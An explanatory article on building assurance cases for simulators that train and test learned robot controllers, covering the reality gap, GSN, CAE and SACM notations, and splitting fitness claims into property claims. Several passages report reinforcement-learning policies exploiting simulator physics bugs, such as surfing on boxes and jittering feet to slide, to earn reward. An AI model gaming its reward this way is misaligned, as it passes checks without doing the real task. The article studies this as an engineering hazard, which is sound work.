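# Safety arguments for simulators that train and test learned controllers

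## Why a simulator needs a safety argument of its own

A safety argument for a simulator is a structured case, backed by evidence and open to review, that the simulator is good enough for a particular job, in this case training and testing learned controllers. A controller is the part of a machine that turns sensor readings into commands, and a learned controller gets its behaviour from training instead of from rules that an engineer wrote. A simulator is software that computes how the machine and its surroundings respond to those commands. Developers of robots and vehicles do much of their training and testing in simulators because practice there costs little and a crash hurts nobody. However, any conclusion they draw about a controller this way is only as trustworthy as the simulator.

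### How a controller learns in a simulator

Many learned controllers come from reinforcement learning, a systematic form of trial and error. At each time step the controller receives the current state, such as the machine's position and what lies around it, and chooses an action. The simulator then computes the next state, along with a reward, a number that scores how the step went. Over many thousands of steps, training adjusts the controller's rule for choosing actions, called its policy, so as to raise the total reward it can expect:

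$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_t\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Every next state comes from the simulator, not the real machine, so training produces a policy for the simulated world. How well that policy works on a real floor depends on how much the two worlds differ in ways that affect its performance.

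*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes a small two-wheeled delivery vehicle, which serves as the running example from here on. The controller sets the speed of each wheel between −1 and 1. Its input is 48 numbers from three rings of 16 range sensors, one ring each for the goal, unsafe zones and obstacles. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and loses one at every time step whatever it does, so a mission lasts at most 250 steps. Eight unsafe zones represent anything that might damage the cargo, such as radiation or magnetism. There is also one obstacle, and hitting it ends the mission. The positions of all these things change at random from mission to mission. The controller is rewarded for progress towards the goal, with a small penalty for each step in an unsafe zone and a penalty a hundred times larger for a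 collision.

The vehicle has three safety requirements:

- It reaches the goal with energy left with a probability of at least 0.6.
- It spends no more than 20 time steps of a mission in unsafe zones.
- It collides with the obstacle with a probability of at most 0.1 per mission.

The second requirement comes from a hazard study, which found that the cargo is at substantial risk at around 20 steps in total. The third protects the people who would have to fetch a damaged vehicle. Its wording in the paper is ambiguous, but its formal check makes sense only as an upper limit of 0.1 on collisions. These numbers are lenient for a machine that might share a floor with people, and they are best taken as an illustration.

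The plainest reason to train a vehicle in simulation rather than on a real floor is that a controller that learns about collisions from a penalty has to collide in order to learn. Learning on hardware is possible when the hardware is sturdy enough. Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, built a four-legged robot weighing 1.2 kg, with oversized motors and joints that cannot strike each other, and it learned to walk from scratch in about an hour. Even so, a leg broke in one run, the feet wore through, and dust from the wooden floor gradually changed the friction. The same team also trained 2,304 policies in simulation, each on the equivalent of about 13 hours of walking. One physical robot would have needed more than three years of continuous operation to gather the same total experience.

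### Training experience and test verdicts

Developers use a simulator both to train a learned controller and to test it. During training, the simulator generates the states and rewards from which the controller learns its policy. After training, developers run the finished controller through simulated missions and score each outcome as a pass or a fail. Errors in the simulator cause harm in both uses, but in different ways.

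Training pushes a policy towards whatever earns reward, which may include exploiting a mistake in the simulator. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how Baker and colleagues trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground. The seekers learned to get past the hiders' walls by surfing on top of boxes, which a bug in the physics allowed. This was harmless because the agents only had to play the game, but policies for the Open Ant had to work on a physical robot. In early experiments, they earned high rewards in simulation by jittering the robot's feet at high speed to slide forward, a gait that the physical robot could not reproduce. Lupu and colleagues removed the flaw by adjusting how the simulator handles contact with the ground, then checked that rapid commands no longer made the simulated robot slide. Simulators learned from data have the same weakness. In *Auditing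 a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), policies that almost never fell in the simulator fell in all 80 episodes of a physics test.

A simulator can report false failures or miss real ones. *SimFusion* (2026), a method for testing automated driving with a low-fidelity simulator and a high-fidelity one, separates spurious failures, which only the low-fidelity simulator reports, from genuine failures that it misses. Spurious failures waste effort, but missed failures are more serious. The same distinction applies when a simulator is compared with a real road or factory floor, where a missed failure means that a dangerous controller has passed its test.

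A simulator can also rank controllers in the wrong order. Lupu and colleagues ran ten policies with a range of simulated scores on the physical robot for ten minutes each. All of them walked in the right direction, but the best policy in simulation came sixth on the robot. Chance may explain part of the change in ranking, because the runs were short. Still, a team that picks its controller by simulated score cannot assume that it has picked the best one.

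In 500 random test missions, the delivery vehicle's controller reached the goal 60.8% of the time, against a requirement of 60%. If the simulator overstates the success rate by one percentage point, the true rate is below the requirement.

The two jobs also interact. Imrie and colleagues used one simulator, Safety-Gymnasium, for both training and testing. Suppose that its wheels grip better than real wheels do on a dusty warehouse floor. Training would then favour routes that pass close to the obstacle, because the simulated vehicle always turns in time. The test missions would have the same excess grip and record few collisions. Running more of them would not reveal the error, and the first sign of trouble would be a real vehicle sliding into a shelf. The paper describes Safety-Gymnasium as capturing the vehicle's dynamics "perfectly", which is fair only because the vehicle exists only in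 the simulator. The team leaves a physical robot to future work.

### The reality gap, and what "valid" means

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) defines the reality gap as the difference between the simulated and the real environment. Every simulator has one because every simulator uses approximations. Real friction varies across a floor, and real joints have play in them. A real battery's voltage drops under load, which reduces the force the motors can deliver, but simulators rarely model this. The delivery vehicle's simulated battery is cruder than most, since it drains by exactly one unit per step whether the vehicle is moving fast or standing still.

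The survey keeps the reality gap apart from the performance gap, which is the difference in how well one given policy does in the two environments:

$$G_{\text{perf}}=\left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right|$$

A large reality gap can go with a small performance gap if the policy tolerates the differences between simulation and reality or never encounters them. But a small performance gap does not show that the policy is as safe in reality as in simulation. $J$ is a total of rewards, so a vehicle that arrives sooner but collides more often in reality might earn the same total in both. The requirement on collisions therefore needs a separate comparison of collisions in simulation and in reality.

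In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for a soft robotic fish in a crude simulator, where the force of the water on the body depends only on the body's current velocity and there is no wake. A policy that could command the tail directly settled on a fast, tiny flutter in this simulator, a motion for which nobody had checked the water model. The team therefore placed a signal generator between the policy and the tail, and capped its frequency at the top of the range in which they had fitted the model to the real fish. The policy then controlled the fish in an outdoor pool without further tuning.

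In the pool, the fish came within 5 cm of the target in 11 of 22 trials with a static target. In the simulator, a policy had to reach more than 95% of its targets to advance from one stage of training to the next. The conditions differed, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the simulator was good enough to train a fish to swim to targets and would have been a poor predictor of how often it reaches them. Without the frequency cap, the results would not support even the claim that the simulator was good enough for training.

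This is why calling a simulator "valid" always means that it is valid for a stated use. Sargent (2015), in *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, adds that a model may be valid under one set of conditions and invalid under another, and that its developers should decide how accurate it must be before they build it, or very early on. He also points out that failure under any one set of intended conditions makes the model invalid for its purpose, while success under many sets does not guarantee success under all of them.

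Three terms describe the work of getting there, and people outside the field often run them together. The definitions in DoD (2024), the US Department of Defense's instruction on modelling and simulation, are widely applicable:

- *Verification* determines whether the simulator matches its developer's own description and specifications. A friction formula with a sign error in the code is a verification problem.
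- *Validation* determines how accurately the simulator represents the real world, from the perspective of the specific intended use. If the code is right but the friction value belongs to dry concrete and the warehouse floor is wet, validation should catch it.
- *Accreditation* is the official certification that the simulator is acceptable for a specific purpose. A simulator with accreditation for comparing route planners has none for signing off a collision limit.

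A simulator used to test controllers can naturally be judged by how well it serves that use. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) proposes to study how much fidelity is needed for simulated and physical tests to support the same engineering decision, such as a pass or a fail. It also warns that two simulators can agree with each other without either matching real driving, because they may share the same wrong assumption.

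### From safety cases to arguments about simulations

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. "Assurance case" is the general term for the same kind of argument about any property. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) distinguishes three elements. A claim is a true-or-false statement that someone wants to establish. Evidence is the material that supports it, such as a test result, an analysis or a record of a review. The argument explains why this evidence is enough to support this claim, which test results alone do not do. A simulator cannot directly injure anyone, so its case is strictly an assurance case about fitness for purpose. It matters for safety because the controller's own safety case relies on it.

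Safety cases grew out of industrial accidents. The British nuclear industry adopted them after the Windscale accident of 1957. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens recommended that those who create risks should be responsible for controlling them, and that regulators should set goals instead of prescribing methods. Accidents at Flixborough, where 28 people died, and at Seveso in Italy moved the chemical industry in the same direction. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases for the offshore industry. According to Rushby, reportable offshore accidents fell by more than 75% within a decade, though this does not prove that the reform caused the fall.

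The early documents were mostly narrative. In the late 1970s, engineers were working on the British case for an American reactor design whose shutdown system relied on computers. They had no good way to include the computers in that case, so they required an explicit argument linking evidence to goals. Long prose arguments were hard to review, and in the 1990s researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) for presenting the argument as a diagram. The consultancy Adelard developed a similar notation, Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE).

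York was also where the method was extended to simulations. *Argument-driven Validation of Computer Simulations* (Ghetiu, Polack and Bown, 2010) argues that simulation software can hide programming errors and flawed designs that bias its results, and that a collection of separate validation tests does not by itself give a reason to trust it. The paper proposes arguing validity in GSN, with separate claims for the scientific model, its implementation in software and the set-up of the experiments. It acknowledges that such an argument can never prove a simulation valid, only support the claim that it meets specified requirements. *Structured Argumentation for Simulation-Based Research* (Ghetiu, 2012) extends the notation for scientific use and stresses how hard it is to state a compelling argument, even in a journal article.

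The fullest early example comes from biology. Alden, Andrews and colleagues had built a simulator of how Peyer's patches, small immune organs in the gut, form in mice before birth. It follows individual cells as they migrate and gather into clusters, and its purpose was to study why cells move differently near a growing cluster. *Using argument notation to engineer biological simulations with increased confidence* (2015) presents their argument for the simulator. The top claim is that the model adequately represents the biology. Four subclaims support it: the underlying data are adequate, the simplifications are appropriate, simulated cells move like real ones at 12 hours, and clusters form as they should by 72 hours.

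The team compared the movement of simulated cells with that of cells in laboratory culture, separately for cells within 50 micrometres of a cluster and those further away, and found no significant difference in either group. A test can fail to find a difference because there is none or because the samples are too small to reveal it, so anyone who relies on such a test should say which is more likely. The simulator also simplifies the accepted account of cluster formation, using one chemical signal instead of three and one receptor instead of two. The team justified this with published experiments in which blocking one receptor changed the clustering significantly and blocking the other did not.

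Writing the argument down also showed that one claim about real clusters lacked supporting evidence, because nobody had measured them quantitatively. Alden and colleagues left the claim in the diagram with the symbol for an undeveloped claim, so readers can see that the team does not claim to reproduce the clusters quantitatively. For other features of the clusters, the team relied on the opinion of the biologists it worked with. An undeveloped claim is a respectable outcome in research, because a laboratory can use it to decide what to measure next. In a safety case, however, all claims must eventually rest on evidence. If the delivery vehicle's developers had no measurements of wheel grip on wet floors, they would have to obtain some or keep the vehicle off wet floors.

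The University of York has since added the general demand to its Body of Knowledge, which gives guidance on assuring robots and autonomous systems. Objective 2.7, in *Using simulation*, requires simulations used in assurance to provide "a representation of the real world sufficient for their use". The guidance includes both training and testing among those uses, and says that what is sufficient depends on what is being modelled and why. A simulation of sensing needs to match the raw data from the real sensors in detail and include environmental effects such as weather, but it doesn't need a detailed model of how the vehicle moves. The delivery vehicle's simulator needs to model both sensing and motion in detail, because the vehicle's controller reads the sensors and drives the wheels, and a mistake in either can cause a collision.

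## How the argument is drawn: GSN, CAE and SACM

An argument that the delivery vehicle's simulator models both sensing and motion well enough can run to dozens of claims, each with its own measurements and assumptions. Its author can write it as ordinary prose. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) describes free text as the typical approach in industry, because it is more flexible and developers don't have to learn a notation. But a claim about wheel grip may depend on a measurement in one report and an assumption in another. Wei, Kelly and colleagues (2019), in *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, point out that many such cross-references can disrupt the flow of the main argument. GSN and CAE replace the cross-references with a diagram of boxes and arrows. The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) is a data model that software tools can use to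 exchange and check such arguments.

### GSN's elements and links

The reference for GSN is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard*, published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association of safety engineers. Version 3, released in May 2021, is current and defines six core elements and a marker for unfinished work.

| Element | Shape | Content | Example for the simulator |
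|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim, as a full sentence | "Simulated stopping distance is within 10% of the real distance." |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | A short description of an argument step | "Argument over stopping and turning" |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | "Log of test drives" |
| Context | Rectangle with rounded corners | A document or statement that sets the scope or defines a term | "Dry, level concrete" |
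| Assumption | Oval with the letter A | A statement that the author deliberately leaves without support | "The test vehicle's wheels are typical of the fleet's." |
| Justification | Oval with the letter J | The reason for a claim or an argument step | "Training already varies grip by more than 10%." |
| Undeveloped marker | Hollow diamond below a goal or strategy | A sign that the author has not developed this line of argument | Below "Simulated grip on wet floors is accurate." |

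A GSN goal is a claim, and has nothing to do with the goal that the vehicle drives towards.

Two kinds of arrow connect the elements. "Supported by" has a solid arrowhead and runs down from a goal to the goal, strategy or solution that supports it, or from a strategy to a goal. It cannot link a strategy directly to a solution, so an author who writes the strategy "Argument from braking tests" must put a goal between it and the test log. That goal states what the log is supposed to establish, which a reviewer needs to know. "In context of" has a hollow arrowhead and links a goal or a strategy to a context, an assumption or a justification.

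Context and assumptions apply to everything below the element they are attached to, while a justification applies only to its own element. If the top claim about the simulator has an attached assumption that floors are dry, that assumption also covers a branch about collisions that someone else adds a year later. The person adding the branch doesn't need to repeat the assumption, and a reader who starts there may never see it.

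SCSC treats the support arrows below a goal as a single unit, meaning that the subclaims *together* are enough to establish the claim. A strategy explains the step but doesn't change the logic. As a result, when an author has two independent tests for the same claim, the diagram looks the same whether either test would be enough alone or the claim needs both. A reader cannot tell from the arrows whether the claim would still hold if one test turned out to be worthless.

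An author can defend a particular link by marking it with an assurance claim point, a small solid square that refers the reader to a separate argument. Separating the argument keeps the main diagram readable. A square on the arrow between a claim about stopping distance and the log of test drives would lead to the reasons for thinking that the log establishes the claim. A square on the circle that represents the log would lead to reasons for trusting the log, such as the calibration of the cameras. Version 3 introduced these squares, along with symbols for recording objections.

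### Modules, away goals and patterns

A complete case for a vehicle does not fit on one page, and different teams write different parts of it, so GSN lets authors divide an argument into modules, such as one for the simulator and one for the controller. When the controller's team needs the claim "Simulated collision rates are accurate enough for testing", it draws an *away goal*, which is a rectangle with a line across its lower half and the name of the simulator's module below the line. The away goal repeats the original claim word for word, but the argument supporting the claim stays in the simulator's module. The simulator's team decides which claims other modules may cite and marks them as public.

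A paper in the *Proceedings of the 18th International Overture Workshop* (2021) uses an away goal in its safety argument. It follows an earlier case in which the away goal was the claim that a simulation tool adequately models the environmental conditions affecting part of a system.

Anyone who draws an away goal also asserts that the two modules' conditions are compatible. Suppose the simulator's team measured grip on dry concrete, while the controller's team is arguing about the whole warehouse, including a loading bay where rain blows in. The away goal would look correct, but the argument would be wrong. GSN has a *contract* module, which sets out how claims in one module support a claim in another and can include an argument that their conditions agree, but someone still has to notice that the grip measurements don't cover the wet loading bay.

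A pattern is an argument with blanks, written in curly brackets, as in "{Property} of the simulator is accurate enough for {use}". A solid ball on an arrow means that the branch below repeats, for example once for each property. A hollow ball marks an optional branch, and a solid diamond marks a choice, with a label such as "1 of 3". Every pattern should come with a written description of what it is for, when it applies and what work remains after using it. Normally the author must fill or remove all the blanks before delivering the argument. As an exception, Version 3 lets the author draw a repetitive argument once and supply the values in a table.

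A table with one row per property shortens the argument, but it also makes it easy to fill in the names without asking whether the same reasoning suits each property. Comparing a simulated stopping distance with a real one is straightforward, but the same form of argument would be a poor fit for a range sensor whose errors depend on the obstacle's material. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote a set of argument templates at Adelard for autonomous systems with machine-learning components, contrast templates that need only a few details, like a legal form for a will, with templates that leave the hard thinking to the user. Their own templates provide scaffolding for that thinking and discuss the issues alongside each structure.

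### Claims, Arguments, Evidence

CAE has fewer parts than GSN: claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. An "argument" in CAE is a single step, not the whole diagram. A claim that the author asserts without support counts as an assumption. Definitions, context and explanations can go into a hexagon labelled "Other", which plays no part in the logic. CAE's arrows run from the evidence up to the claim, the opposite direction from GSN's.

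CAE's most useful feature for a simulator is the *side claim*, which states why an argument step is valid. If an author supports "the simulator models the wheels accurately" with one subclaim about stopping and another about turning, the side claim must be something like "stopping and turning are the only wheel behaviour that matters". Once written out, the side claim can be challenged and needs its own support.

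Bloomfield and colleagues describe five standard kinds of argument step, called blocks, which came out of an analysis of real safety cases:

- *Decomposition* splits a claim into parts. A claim about the vehicle's motion becomes one claim about stopping and one about turning.
- *Substitution* replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent object. Engineers measure one test vehicle and apply the result to the fleet, and the side claim is that the vehicles are alike in the ways that matter.
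- *Evidence incorporation* connects a claim to evidence that directly supports it. A log of test drives supports a claim about what happened on those drives.
- *Concretion* makes a vague claim precise. "Accurate enough" becomes "within 10%".
- *Calculation or proof* derives a claim mathematically. A vehicle that brakes at the limit of its grip on a level floor stops in a distance $d=v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $v$ is its speed, $\mu$ the friction coefficient and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. If the simulator's friction coefficient is at most 10% too high, the real stopping distance is at most 10% longer than the simulated one. The side claim is that the formula applies to this vehicle.

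The blocks make it easier to see what kind of mistake to look for. Anyone with the inputs can check a calculation for mathematical errors. Concretion can go wrong even when the mathematics is right, because the author may have made the wrong thing precise. With the robotic fish of Maloney and colleagues, for example, someone who defined "accurate" as a number for training could not reuse that number when the goal is to predict how often the fish reaches its targets.

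Bloomfield and colleagues also give a ready-made fragment for claims about properties. It replaces the claim that a component has some property with the claim that the component meets a set of requirements. The side claim is that the requirements capture the property, and supporting it means showing that they are well-defined, complete and valid. For a simulator, this is often the hard part. Checking that simulated stopping distances are within 10% is routine, but explaining why 10% is the right requirement takes an understanding of the controller.

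### One claim in both notations

The claim "the simulator's wheel dynamics are accurate enough for training" is small enough to write out in full in both notations. The test drives and percentages below are invented, since Imrie and colleagues' vehicle exists only in simulation. Indented text can show the same structure as a GSN diagram. *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation* (2023) uses a text form of GSN because it suits a language model's output.

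```
G1 (goal): The simulator's wheel dynamics are accurate enough
           for training.
  C1 (context): Dry, level concrete
  J1 (justification): Training varies the wheels' response by 20%
                      either way, which covers an error of 10%.
  S1 (strategy): Argument over stopping and turning
    A1 (assumption): The test vehicle's wheels are typical
                     of the fleet's.
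    G2 (goal): Simulated stopping distance is within 10%
               of the real distance.
      Sn1 (solution): Log of 60 test drives
    G3 (goal): Simulated turning rate is within 10%
               of the real rate.
      Sn1 (solution): Log of 60 test drives
```

In CAE, with side claims, the same argument looks like this:

```
Claim 1: The simulator's wheel dynamics are accurate enough
         for training on dry, level concrete.
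  Argument (decomposition): Stopping and turning
    Side claim: No other wheel behaviour matters to training.
    Claim 2: Simulated stopping is accurate enough for training.
      Argument (concretion): "Accurate enough" means within 10%.
        Side claim: Training tolerates an error of 10%, because it
                    varies the wheels' response by 20% either way.
        Claim 3: Simulated stopping distance is within 10%
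                 of the fleet's.
          Argument (substitution): One test vehicle for the fleet
            Side claim: Its wheels are typical of the fleet's.
            Claim 4: Simulated stopping distance is within 10%
                     of the test vehicle's.
              Argument (evidence incorporation): Direct comparison
                Evidence 1: Log of 60 test drives
    Claim 5: Simulated turning is accurate enough for training.
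      (The same steps as under Claim 2, again with Evidence 1)
```

The GSN version is shorter, and a reviewer can quickly find the floor, the assumption and the reason for the 10% because each has its own shape. But Strategy S1 relies on stopping and turning being enough, and nothing in GSN prompts the author to defend that. In CAE the author has to write "No other wheel behaviour matters to training", which looks doubtful because wheels can also slip when the vehicle speeds up. A careful GSN author who thought of this claim could put it in an assumption or behind an assurance claim point.

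The CAE version has weaknesses too. The condition about the floor is now just four words in the top claim, and the assumption about the test vehicle's wheels looks like any other claim with nothing below it. Side claims also help only if people write them down. Bloomfield and colleagues often omit them from their diagrams to save space, though they note that a real application would need them. The fragment above omits the side claim that the log is complete and correct, which the last step needs.

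C1 in the GSN version has an ambiguity that critics of GSN have long complained about. "Dry, level concrete" may mean that the claim holds only on such a floor, which limits the claim, or that the warehouse has such a floor, which is a statement of fact that somebody should check. Selviandro (2021), in *Metamodel-Driven Development of an Assurance Case Notation*, reports that Graydon criticised GSN's definition of context as ambiguous and that Rushby and colleagues shared this view. The remedy is to write the limit into the claim and put the fact about the warehouse into a goal or an assumption.

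Neither version shows how good the evidence is. The 60 drives might cover every speed and load the vehicle will meet, or somebody might have made them all in one afternoon with an empty vehicle. The entry would look the same either way, so a reviewer has to open the log to find out.

### Why the tree is often a graph

SCSC defines a GSN structure as a directed acyclic graph, so its arrows have a direction, an element may have several parents, and no chain of arrows may lead back to where it started. People usually call these diagrams trees, but in a tree each element has at most one parent. Here, the log of test drives supports two claims. A drawn GSN diagram would show the log as one circle with two arrows leading to it, while the indented text has to list it twice.

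If the team discovers that a camera was out of calibration during the drives, the claims about stopping and turning both lose their support, because they rest on the same log. A reader of the indented version might have counted that log as two separate pieces of evidence and been more confident than a single log warrants.

The ban on loops rules out an argument that comes naturally to people who work with simulators: the simulator must be accurate because the controller trained in it drives well, and the controller must drive well because it passed its tests in the simulator. This loop would be obvious in a single diagram, but it is easier to miss when the argument is split between the simulator's module and the controller's. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) lists cycles and shared nodes among the things that make safety arguments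 hard to check, which suggests that people sometimes draw loops despite the rule.

### What SACM adds

A circle in a GSN diagram may contain the words "Log of 60 test drives", but GSN has no built-in way to link the circle to the actual file. Engineers originally used GSN and CAE for paper documents, where naming the evidence was enough. SACM, from the Object Management Group (OMG), an industry body that sets software standards, defines an assurance case as data. It specifies the kinds of item a case may contain, the information each item carries and the permitted links between them. The latest formal version of OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026) is 2.3, from October 2023, and a beta of version 2.4 followed in September 2026.

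In SACM, the test log can have its own record, with a version and a date, which the argument can link to. A project can define "stopping distance" once, in a shared vocabulary, so that the simulator's team does not measure it from the braking command while the controller's team measures it from when the brakes take effect. A claim can be written in several languages, including a formal one that software can analyse. Authors can also package parts of an argument with an interface, much like GSN modules but in finer detail.

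The other purpose is to exchange arguments between tools. Wei and colleagues cite a survey that found 32 tools supporting GSN, and they note that tools commonly use their own versions of GSN's data model. A team may therefore have trouble opening an argument from a supplier that uses a different tool. A common format helps only if all tools translate arguments into it in the same way, which they did not do with SACM 1.0.

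An annex to version 2.4 of OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* sets out the translation from GSN element by element. An away goal becomes a citation of the original claim. Assumptions and justifications both become claims, with the statuses "assumed" and "axiomatic" respectively. A justification such as J1 is therefore also a claim, and it is accepted without support.

Once an argument is data, software can check its form, for instance by rejecting a strategy that links directly to a solution. *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype that connects an SACM argument to the engineering files behind it. When a file changes, the tool works out which parts of the argument the change affects. Wei, Foster and colleagues demonstrated it on the safety case of an autonomous underwater vehicle. It would be valuable for a simulator, which may get a new version every few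 weeks. If a developer changed the friction model after the test drives, such a tool could flag the claims about stopping and turning for review, but an engineer would still have to judge whether 10% was a sensible threshold in the first place.

SACM had no graphical notation of its own until version 2.1, which adopted one that Selviandro had designed. People who know GSN can keep drawing in it and use a tool to translate their diagrams into SACM.

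### Do readers understand diagrams better than prose?

SCSC names better comprehension as the key benefit of an explicit notation such as GSN. Wei and colleagues report that companies using GSN understand their arguments better and agree on them more quickly. Wei's team includes originators of GSN, and their report is based on experience rather than a controlled test.

A proper test would give some reviewers a safety argument in GSN and others the same argument in prose, then measure how well each group understands the argument and how many planted flaws each group finds. There seems to be no such published experiment. The closest evidence comes from studies of other comparisons or other documents, and it is mixed.

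Selviandro ran user studies of the new SACM notation with novices and experienced users of assurance cases. The experienced users found it more intuitive than an existing notation. The novices built assurance cases in SACM's notation and in GSN, so their results compare two diagram notations and do not compare either with prose.

Diagrams helped readers in some experiments in neighbouring fields. Staron, Burden and Heldal worked on an experiment and a replication in which 87 students in Italy and Sweden answered questions about software requirements. Adding diagrams to the written specification improved comprehension significantly and made no difference to the time the students took. Because the diagrams were added to the text, the result does not show that a diagram can replace it. Volden-Freberg and Erdogan (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Comprehensibility of Graphical Security Risk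 Models*, gave one group graphical notes on security risks and another group the same kind of notes as text. The groups understood the models equally well, but the group with graphical notes took on average 23% less time on each task.

Other results favour structured text over diagrams. In experiments on security risk assessments, both students and 61 professionals with an average of nine years' experience extracted information more accurately from tables than from diagrams. However, a safety reviewer also has to follow a chain of reasoning and notice what is missing from it, and these experiments provide little evidence about which format is better for that.

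Practitioners tend to favour diagrams, but not all do. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports interviews with 19 practitioners. Seventeen had used a structured notation such as GSN, 13 had used narrative reports, and 11 had used both. Many said that notations helped them and their colleagues organise information, but four expressed negative views. One of the four complained that the details of the notation distract from an argument's premises and reasoning.

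Diagrams may also influence the people who write the argument. BlackBerry QNX, a software company, refers to "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias, because its users set out to find an argument that the system is safe. The concern is reasonable, but people who write safety cases in prose usually start with the same aim, so the bias is hard to attribute to the notation.

On this evidence, the delivery vehicle's team has no good reason to make reviewers choose between a diagram and text. The diagram can show the argument's structure and gaps, and the text can explain why each step holds. Bloomfield and colleagues provide a written walkthrough for each of their templates because "a case is far more than the graphical presentation".

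## Splitting "the simulator is good enough" into property claims

No test can show that "the simulator is good enough", because the claim doesn't specify what the simulator has to be good enough for. The Alan Turing Institute's *Components of an Assurance Case* distinguishes a goal claim, which gives an argument its direction but is too broad to link to evidence, from the property claims below it, which are specific enough to check. It also notes that a necessary and sufficient set of property claims can be hard to find. Engineers can split the goal claim in several ways, and their choice affects which gaps they are likely to notice.

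### Making the top claim precise

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) sets out an assurance argument for a simulator of UK air traffic. The top claim is that the simulator has "sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses". Six context items define the terms that this claim leaves open. The airspace is the part that London's area control centre manages between 19,500 and 66,000 feet, which excludes most drones and helicopters. The intended use is training and testing AI agents as air traffic controllers, although the simulator might also help people plan routes or redesign airspace.

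A claim about the delivery vehicle's simulator needs the same kind of detail. It has to specify the simulator's version, because evidence about an old friction model may not apply to a new one. It also has to specify conditions such as the floor, speed and mission length, and whether the simulator is for training or testing, because this affects which controllers the claim must cover. A claim about testing can be limited to one finished controller, but a claim about training has to cover every policy that might arise during training, including clumsy early ones and any that would exploit a flaw in the simulated physics.

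Keane and colleagues assume that they can assure their simulator separately from the agents that use it, but acknowledge that the two together might behave in ways nobody could anticipate from studying each alone. A companion paper, *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026), leaves open whether to assure them separately or jointly. Naming the controller in the claim is the cautious choice, because the team then has to review the argument again whenever the controller changes.

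For testing, a simulator is good enough if its verdicts hold in reality. *SimVerity* (2026), which studies when success in simulation survives physical deployment, cites a hierarchy of simulator validity whose highest level is the transfer of verdicts. It measures agreement separately for each property, and one of its measures covers passes in simulation that become failures in deployment.

The delivery vehicle may collide in at most 10% of missions. Let $p_{\text{sim}}$ be a controller's collision probability in the simulator and $p_{\text{real}}$ its collision probability in the warehouse. A suitable claim might then be:

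$$p_{\text{real}}\le p_{\text{sim}}+0.02$$

If this is true, any controller with a simulated collision probability of 8% or less also meets the limit in reality. The inequality only limits how far the simulator can underestimate the collision probability, because missed failures matter more than spurious ones. Imrie and colleagues' controller collided in 5.4% of 500 random test missions. Adding the tolerance gives 7.4%, which leaves 2.6 percentage points below the limit for chance variation in the tests.

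*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) uses a definition under which a claim limits both the value of a property and the uncertainty about whether the value is within those limits. To meet this definition, the team would have to add a confidence level, such as 95%.

A tolerance of two percentage points would be too loose for the requirement that the vehicle reach its goal in 60% of missions, because the controller achieved only 60.8% in the simulator. The limit of 20 time steps in unsafe zones applies to each mission, so a claim about the average across missions would not show that the controller meets it. Each requirement therefore needs its own top claim, and the rest of this section develops the one about collisions.

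### Splitting by property

Imrie and colleagues build on AMLAS, a method from the University of York for assuring machine-learning components. York developed AMLAS for supervised learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of labelled examples, and it calls for requirements on four properties of those examples. A controller that learns by trial and error has no such dataset. But the simulator generates its experience, so Imrie and colleagues apply the same four properties there:

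- *Accuracy* means that the simulator reproduces real dynamics.
- *Completeness* means that it covers the operating environment. A set of security-camera images would need both day and night, and a simulated warehouse would need its ramps and loading bay.
- *Relevance* means that the simulated inputs to the controller mirror those in the deployed system.
- *Balance* means that training explores widely and revisits states where appropriate.

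The simulator alone cannot provide balance, because the states that come up also depend on the controller's choices, the rewards and the starting positions. Imrie and colleagues therefore address balance in the training plan, which places every object uniformly at random and lets training missions run for up to 500 steps, twice what the battery allows, to encourage exploration. The verification team then ran 250 missions that started the trained controller 20 to 30 centimetres from the obstacle. It reached the goal 57.6% of the time and spent an average of 23.5 steps in unsafe zones, so it failed two of its three requirements. One possible reason is that random placement rarely produced such starts during training. A claim about the simulator's accuracy would not have revealed this problem, since the vehicle was trained and tested in the same simulated world.

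Unlike a dataset, a simulator is also a running program, so the list needs additions. The software has to compute what its specification describes. Its results should be repeatable, meaning that the same version, controller, starting positions and random seed produce the same mission. An engineer who finds a collision can then replay it and look for the cause. The simulator's timing has to be realistic too. *AI Sandboxes* (2026), a framework for assessing environments for testing AI systems, treats timing as a separate dimension and notes that simulation in fixed steps hides missed deadlines. In such a simulation, the vehicle stands still until the controller has computed its next command, however long that takes, while a real vehicle would keep moving.

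A list of property claims can show that a simulator is good enough only if all the claims cover the same conditions. Suppose a team measures a simulator's accuracy on the open warehouse floor, then adds ramps to make it more complete. The team now has evidence that the simulator is accurate and evidence that it is complete, but nobody has checked whether the simulated vehicle moves correctly on a ramp.

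### Splitting by component

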